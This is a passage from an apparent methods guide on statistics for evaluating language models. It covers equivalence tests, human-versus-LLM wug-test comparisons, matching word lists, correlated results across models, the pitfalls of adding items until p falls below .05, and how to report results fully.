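The per-item differences average 0.7 bits with a standard deviation of 2.0 and a standard error of 0.58, so t(11) = 1.21 and p = .25. The 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 2.0 bits, so the data show neither that A has the stronger preference nor that the two models are alike. Treating the two sets of scores as independent would have given a standard error of 0.83.

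### "No different from people"

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, gave people and six language models a wug test, which checks whether someone can apply a grammatical rule to an invented word, as in "one wug, two wugs". The test used 30 invented words in each of four languages, such as "bocket" and "mucumber" in English, and 40 people per language typed the plurals. The comparison between people and ChatGPT-4 gave p = .96, and the paper describes the performance of people and language models as remarkably similar.

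The estimated difference was only −0.06 log-odds, but its standard error was 1.29, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.6 to 2.5 log-odds. From a starting accuracy of 92%, close to the human average, this interval covers accuracies from 46% to 99%. The standard error is probably so large because the regression counts ChatGPT-4 as a single participant, who might by chance be unusually good or bad. Even with p = .96, the result does not show that ChatGPT-4 matches people.

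Pooling the languages also cancels out differences in opposite directions. With BERT excluded because it failed almost completely in every language, the other five language models did better than people in English (p = .008). Mistral got every English word right, while people averaged 84.8%. In Catalan, the estimated odds of a correct answer were about 2.7 times as high for people as for the models, but the difference was not significant (p = .10). The estimates favoured the models in Spanish and people in Greek, and neither difference was significant. "No overall difference" is therefore a poor description of the data, and "no difference in Catalan" would also be wrong.

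The English gap between people and language models depends partly on the words tested. The plural rule is simple, but some invented words look like irregular ones, and both people and models turned "sungus" into "sungi". People also made typing mistakes, or wrote real words such as "computer" for "fomputer". The comparison allowed words to differ in difficulty but treated the gap between people and models as the same for every word, so another 30 words could give a different gap. The researchers also filtered people and models differently. They removed people who got less than half of the test right, which raises the human average, but ran the comparison both with and without BERT.

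To show that language models match people on this task, a researcher would set a limit on the gap, such as 5 percentage points, and run an equivalence test on the per-item gaps within each language.

### Word lists that "match" because p is above .05

A related mistake comes before the experiment starts, when researchers take a non-significant difference between their materials as proof that the materials match. A researcher who compares two constructions may use different verbs for each and worry that one list contains rarer words. Papers often address this with a sentence such as "the lists did not differ in frequency (p > .05)". Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, looked at articles in *Brain & Language* from 2011 to 2013. In 86 of them, researchers reported fully known properties of their materials or participants, such as word frequency.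 Researchers ran significance tests on these properties in 58 of the 86, and in 47 they took a non-significant result as proof that the groups matched.

A significance test is the wrong way to check that two word lists are matched. It tests for a difference between the populations the words came from, but only the chosen words can affect the scores, and the researcher can calculate the difference between those exactly. The test also has little power when the lists are short. If two lists of 12 verbs came from populations whose mean log frequencies differ by half a standard deviation, the test would detect the difference only about one time in five, and the lists would usually pass as matched.

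Sassenhagen and Alday recommend matching the lists as well as possible, reporting the averages and spreads, and adding the property to the regression, for example:

`score ~ construction + log_frequency + (1 | item)`

Including frequency as a predictor in the regression estimates how much it affects the scores. If the lists hardly overlap in frequency, however, the regression cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of construction. A dozen items also support only one or two such predictors, so careful matching still matters most.

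### The same trend in many language models

When no single language model shows a significant effect, researchers sometimes point out that the effects all go in the same direction. That would be strong evidence if the results were independent. If there were no effect, ten independent results would all have the same sign only about once in 500 studies.

But the language models all score the same sentences. Suppose their effects have a correlation of 0.9 across sentences and the true average effect is zero. A set of sentences that happens to favour the grammatical version will then do so for nearly every model, so all ten models will agree in direction about 60% of the time. Averaging the ten effects lowers the standard error only from 0.57 bits to 0.55, whereas ten separate sets of eleven sentences would lower it to 0.18.

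For example, in both the original GSM-Symbolic study and the new run in its reanalysis, nearly every language model scored lower on the variants than on the original questions. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than their variants by chance, most of the models would show a drop.

The solution is to average each item's effect over the language models and test those averages. A claim about language models in general also has to account for differences between models.

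### Adding sentences until p falls below .05

A researcher with eleven sentences and p = .08 might write one more. If it were the one that scored 5.6 bits, p would drop to .04, and the paper would report twelve sentences and a significant effect. If it scored −0.4, p would rise to .09, and the researcher might write a thirteenth. The published p-value is calculated as if the number of sentences did not depend on the results, so here it is too small.

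Statistics Done Wrong's *Stopping rules and regression to the mean* explains that anyone who tests after every new data point will eventually cross any threshold, even if there is no effect. In a blog post, Regehr simulated repeated checks on a fair coin, and the procedure classified the coin as unfair about 37% of the time instead of 5%. Regehr has also seen software for measuring program speed that automatically repeats a test until it reaches the desired confidence.

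The practice is widespread among experimenters. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) cites a survey of psychologists at major US universities in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. Doing this is even easier with a language model, because the researcher can score a sentence seconds after writing it.

Adding sentences is legitimate if the researcher plans for it. Testing at the usual .05 threshold after 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 sentences raises the Type I error rate to about 14%. Requiring p below .016 at each test keeps it at 5%. A simpler option is to treat the first set as a pilot, write a new set of a fixed size and report the test on the new set alone.

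### Writing it up

*Improving statistical reporting in psychology* contrasts the bare statement that memory load had no effect because p was .92 with a full report of an equivalence test. The full report gives an effect of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.20 and equivalence limits of ±0.20. Even with a p-value of .92, the data only just supported the claim that the effect is small.

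A poor report of the eleven sentences might read:

> The language model did not prefer the grammatical sentences (p = .08), although there was a trend in the expected direction.

The first half claims an absence that the data do not show, and the second half takes it back. Nobody could tell from this how large the preference might be. A sound report is longer:

> We wrote 11 minimal pairs, a number we fixed in advance, and excluded none. Surprisal was higher for the ungrammatical version by 1.13 bits on average (95% interval −0.15 to 2.40; t(10) = 1.97, p = .08). The differences had a standard deviation of 1.90 bits between items, and 8 of the 11 were positive. Before scoring, we chose to treat an effect within ±1 bit as negligible, because neither version is then more than twice as probable as the other. An equivalence test did not show that the effect is within this range (p = .59; 90%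 interval 0.09 to 2.16). We cannot tell from these data whether the language model prefers grammatical sentences of this kind. We ran no other tests.

Whatever the result, other researchers can check and reuse it if the paper comes with the following:

- **Items.** Every sentence in every version, with a note of how the researcher wrote or generated it and which items share a verb or template.
- **Item-level scores.** One row for each item, condition, language model and run or participant, with the same item labels throughout. Without the labels, nobody can run a paired test later.
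- **Formula.** The full regression formula, with any random effects that the researcher removed and why, or a statement that the analysis was a t-test on item averages.
- **Variance components.** The estimated spread between items and between participants. For a t-test on differences, this is their standard deviation.
- **Intervals.** An interval for every effect, including the non-significant ones, and the limit and its justification wherever the paper calls an effect negligible.
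- **Exclusions.** Every sentence, answer, participant or language model that the researcher left out, with the reason and the result when it is put back.
- **Number of tests.** How many constructions, language models, prompts and scoring methods the researcher tried, and how often they checked the results while still adding sentences.
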